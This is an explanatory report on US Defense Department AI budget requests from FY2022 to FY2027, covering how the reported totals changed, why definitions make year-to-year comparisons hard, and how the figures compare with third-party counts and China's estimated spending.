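The $1.8 billion request for AI was about twice the department's figure for FY2022 and the same as its figure for FY2025. Later years are much harder to compare. For FY2026 the department gave a total for autonomous systems rather than for AI, and for FY2027 it requested $58.5 billion for AI and JADC2 together, most of it for computing infrastructure.

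| Fiscal year | AI request | JADC2 request | What the AI figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2022 | $874 million | – | AI |
| FY2023 | $1.1 billion | – | AI |
| FY2024 | $1.8 billion | $1.4 billion | AI, including embedded AI, workforce and data management |
| FY2025 | $1.8 billion | $1.4 billion | AI, workforce and data management |
| FY2026 | No total in the main budget briefing | No total in the main budget briefing | The department gave $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems |
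| FY2027 | $58.5 billion, combined with JADC2 | Included in the AI figure | AI, JADC2 and $46.0 billion of computing infrastructure |

All of these are requests, and Congress did not vote on any of them as a total.

The FY2023 figure is easy to miss because the department did not have it ready when it released that budget in March 2022. McCord, the Comptroller, said officials were "still arm wrestling the database" over the exact amount, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's largest ever RDT&E budget request reflects AI prioritization*. The $1.1 billion figure followed in April. A year later, Fox News reported that the FY2023 request had no dollar figure for AI, and compared the $1.8 billion for FY2024 with the $874 million for FY2022.

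The Department of Defense's *FY2025 Budget Request* repeats both FY2024 totals and describes the AI money in almost the same words. The research account fell from $145.0 billion to $143.2 billion. C4ISRNET (2024) reported that Hicks blamed the spending limits in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. The department rounds the AI figure to the nearest $100 million, so the actual amount could have changed by almost that much without changing the published number. When DefenseScoop (2024) asked what the $1.8 billion covered, officials could not immediately list all the programmes.

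Congress did not pass a regular defense appropriation for FY2025, so the Department of Defense operated under a continuing resolution for the whole year. The department said it had never done so before.

### Did AI funding double between FY2022 and FY2024?

The department's published request doubled, from $874 million to $1.8 billion. The funding itself doubled only if the department counted the same kinds of work in the same accounts both times and Congress provided similar shares of both requests. Inflation matters less, because even if prices had risen by 10 percent between the two years, the increase would still be about 87 percent.

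The department probably changed how it counted AI funding between FY2022 and FY2024. FY2022 began in October 2021, two months before Hicks created the CDAO, which compiled the FY2024 total. The 2021 inventory of AI projects was incomplete, and the department published both figures before it had a common vocabulary for AI. The FY2024 total includes embedded AI, but it is unclear how much embedded AI the FY2022 total included.

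Better counting could greatly increase the reported AI total with no new spending. The drone programme in the earlier example spends $8 million on software for recognising vehicles. If officials had overlooked 116 projects of that size in 2021 and found them by 2023, the total would have risen by $928 million, slightly more than the actual difference of $926 million. Missing projects may explain some of the increase, but nothing suggests that they explain all of it.

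Without an enacted AI total for either year, it is impossible to check whether Congress provided similar shares of the two requests. The figures therefore show that the Pentagon doubled its AI request, but not that AI funding doubled.

### The CDAO's three research lines

Comparing the same budget lines from year to year avoids most of the problems with defining AI. The CDAO's three research lines appear to have had about $362.3 million in FY2023. The $666.8 million requested for them in FY2024 would have been an 84 percent increase.

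Much of that increase may have been for JADC2. Without the $262.95 million that Congress later moved to the JADC2 line, the request was $403.9 million, 11 percent more than the three lines had in FY2023. Some of the FY2023 money was probably also for JADC2, in which case the request for the office's data and AI work grew by more than 11 percent.

For management support, the smallest of the three lines, the comparison also depends on the years chosen. Congress provided $13.1 million for it in FY2023, and the department requested $17.2 million for FY2024, an increase of 31 percent. But the department's forecasts, as listed by HigherGov, fell to $9.2 million for FY2025 and $5.5 million for FY2026, less than half the FY2023 amount.

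This comparison can't go back to FY2022, because the FY2023 request was the first to include the office. Before that, its money was in the budgets of the organisations that Hicks merged. A senior official told reporters in February 2022 that the new office would have a budget of $500 million, Breaking Defense reported. That is well above $362.3 million, perhaps because the $500 million included operation and maintenance money as well as research.

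### A total for autonomy instead of AI

In June 2025, a DefenseScoop reporter asked Pentagon officials for the total AI request for FY2026 and how it compared with FY2025. A senior defense official instead gave a figure of $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems". According to the Department of Defense transcript, *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, the official said this was the first budget to give autonomy its own section. A Navy official added that AI was present in many weapon systems but gave no amount for it.

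Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* lists the main parts:

| Type of system | FY2026 request |
|---|---|
| Unmanned and remotely operated aircraft | $9.4 billion |
| Unmanned surface vessels | $1.7 billion |
| Underwater systems | $734 million |
| Ground vehicles | $210 million |
| Software and other supporting technology | $1.2 billion |

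The official transcript lists $7.34 million for underwater systems, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. If the figure is $734 million, the parts add up to roughly the total.

The $13.4 billion is a poor measure of AI spending. It can include the whole cost of a remotely piloted drone that may use no AI. It would leave out AI software that summarises intelligence reports, because that software is not an autonomous vehicle. Only the last row of the table, 9 percent of the money, is mainly for the software that makes these systems autonomous and helps them work together.

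The $13.4 billion in the fiscal 2026 request was spread across 348 budget lines, according to Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*. MeriTalk had described it as a separate budget line for "autonomy and AI systems". Sherman searched the budget documents for terms such as "autonomous", so the number of lines may not be exact.

President Trump approved the FY2026 defense appropriation on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year, according to the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026). The act was only part of the year's funding, because Congress had already provided extra defense money in a reconciliation law, a type of budget law that the Senate can pass by simple majority.

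### The $58.5 billion request for FY2027

The FY2027 request, published in April 2026, is the first since FY2025 to give an AI total. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's new name for the department, is inconsistent about what the total covers. Its opening chapter gives $58.5 billion for AI and Combined JADC2. A later chapter gives the same amount for AI alone. The first description is probably more accurate, because the parts listed with it include money for JADC2:

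| Purpose | FY2027 request |
|---|---|
| "Sovereign AI Arsenal" (computing infrastructure) | $46.0 billion |
| Adding AI to platforms, systems and daily work | $6.8 billion |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network, for JADC2 | $2.3 billion |
| AI research and development | $2.2 billion |
| Remainder, with no stated purpose | $1.2 billion |

The request grew between 18-fold and 23-fold in three years, to $58.5 billion, measured against the FY2024 figure for AI and JADC2 together. That figure was $3.2 billion, or about $2.6 billion if the AI and JADC2 totals both included the CDAO's largest line. Measuring against the $1.8 billion for AI alone gives 32-fold growth, but the combined figure is a better starting point.

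Even that comparison is misleading, because the $46.0 billion for computing is a multi-year investment with no equivalent of that size in FY2024. It would pay for government-owned supercomputers in secure data centers, regional computing centers near military commands, and smaller computers in containers for troops in the field. The department wants this infrastructure to replace the separate clusters of AI chips that its organisations bought as needed. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls that approach "fiscally unsustainable".

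Excluding computing infrastructure, the request is $12.5 billion, still about four times the combined FY2024 figure. Some of the increase could again come from counting more of the AI inside other systems. The $6.8 billion category includes "department-developed and commercially available" AI for uses from sensing to business administration, and the overview does not break it down by budget line.

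The $46.0 billion is also less certain than an ordinary request. It is part of $350 billion in "mandatory" funding, which the department assumed Congress would provide through another reconciliation law rather than the annual appropriation. If Congress passed the appropriation but not the reconciliation law, at least 79 percent of the $58.5 billion would go unfunded. The mandatory request also contains $2.4 billion for classified work on "AI-enabled deterrence" and $500 million for projects such as AI-assisted maintenance and intelligence reporting. The department does not show where these amounts fit in the $58.5 billion.

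The request still counts drones separately from AI, so spending on autonomy does not explain the jump in the AI figure. If anything, the AI figure leaves out some relevant work, since the drone request includes $4.5 billion for software and controls that let autonomous systems operate together. The overview lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), the slides for the same request, gives more than $74 billion, but that total includes defenses against enemy drones.

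### What became of the CDAO and JADC2?

By FY2027 the department was planning much larger AI programmes than the CDAO had run in FY2024, and officials outside the CDAO were helping to lead them. In November 2025 the under secretary for research and engineering named applied AI as one of six critical technology areas, which replaced a list that had 14 areas in the FY2024 budget. The under secretary also directed the department to deliver AI and autonomy to troops faster.

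The department had also begun to offer commercial AI models to its whole workforce through the GenAI.mil platform. In FY2027 it plans to expand such tools and a shared War Data Platform, work that resembles the CDAO's original task of providing common data and software. The overview presents these as department-wide investments, so their cost does not measure the CDAO's budget.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that drone money was going to a separate office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which tests systems with special operations forces. The request for the group was $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million in FY2026, a more than 240-fold increase in one year.

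JADC2 moved towards specific systems. The department requested $222.9 million for a CDAO-led development line in FY2025, according to HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities*. That is less than the $343.0 million Congress provided for JADC2 in FY2024, but the department published its request in March 2024, 12 days before Biden signed the FY2024 appropriation, so it can't have been responding to the final amount. The two lines also may not cover the same work, because Congress had wanted the Joint Fires Network in the new line.

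For FY2027, the department requested $2.3 billion for that network and the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help commanders make decisions. This is 64 percent more than the $1.4 billion requested for JADC2 in FY2024, but most of the earlier figure was for the CDAO and three service projects. Without a separate FY2027 total for those projects, it is hard to tell whether spending on JADC2 as a whole has grown by more or less than 64 percent.

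### How one count reached $20.9 billion

Deltek, a company that sells market research to government contractors, counted $20.9 billion in AI-related funding in the FY2025 request in *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024). That is almost 12 times the department's official figure of $1.8 billion. About 95 percent of Deltek's total was in the research account.

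Deltek's analysts searched the research and procurement budgets for keywords and added up the full cost of every programme they found, even when only a small part of it was for AI. Their total is useful to contractors looking for programmes that might buy AI, but it greatly overstates spending on AI itself.

Deltek's method also produces a different trend from the department's figures. Deltek's total for FY2025 was only $25 million above its FY2024 figure and $2.4 billion below the level enacted for FY2023, while the department's AI request rose from $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion over the same period. Yet Deltek found more AI-related programmes in FY2025 than in FY2023, and many of the largest had grown. The fall came mainly from one or two large cuts in each part of the department, including an Army missile defense programme and an Air Force programme for aerospace vehicles. Judging by their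 titles, many of these programmes also paid for much besides AI.

Suppose the $100 million drone programme in the earlier example cuts its aircraft spending and raises its AI spending from $8 million to $12 million, so that its total cost falls to $70 million. Deltek's method would record a 30 percent decrease, although AI spending rose by half. In a total covering hundreds of programmes, a few cuts to airframes or missiles can hide growth in software spending.

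The apparent decline may be partly due to comparing an enacted amount with a request. Congress often provides more for research than the department requests, as it did in FY2024. Deltek warned that the lower totals might not mean less money or a lower priority for AI.

### The other $1.8 billion, and China's $1.6 billion

The Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request for FY2024 is easy to confuse with the $1.8 billion that the federal government requested for nondefense AI research in FY2023. The amounts are equal by coincidence, and neither includes the other. At the FY2026 briefing, an official also gave a figure of $1.8 billion for audit-related work, including $200 million for automation and AI.

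Soon after the FY2024 request, Fox News reported that the increase would bring the United States close to China, which was "reportedly" spending about $1.6 billion on military AI. The article does not give the estimate's source, year or method. It attributes the comparison to Parham Eftekhari, an executive at the cybersecurity company CyberRisk Alliance, who cautioned that public estimates of Chinese spending were unverified, which made it hard to judge who was ahead.

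The US figure was a request that Congress had not yet considered, while the Chinese figure was supposed to be actual spending. Converting yuan into dollars also complicates the comparison, because engineers' pay and many other costs are lower in China, so the same amount can buy more there. The definition of AI matters most. By the Pentagon's count, the US request was about 13 percent higher than the Chinese figure, but a total like Deltek's would make it about 13 times as high. If the Chinese estimate covers only contracts that are clearly for AI, it could also miss most of the AI inside China's drones and missiles.
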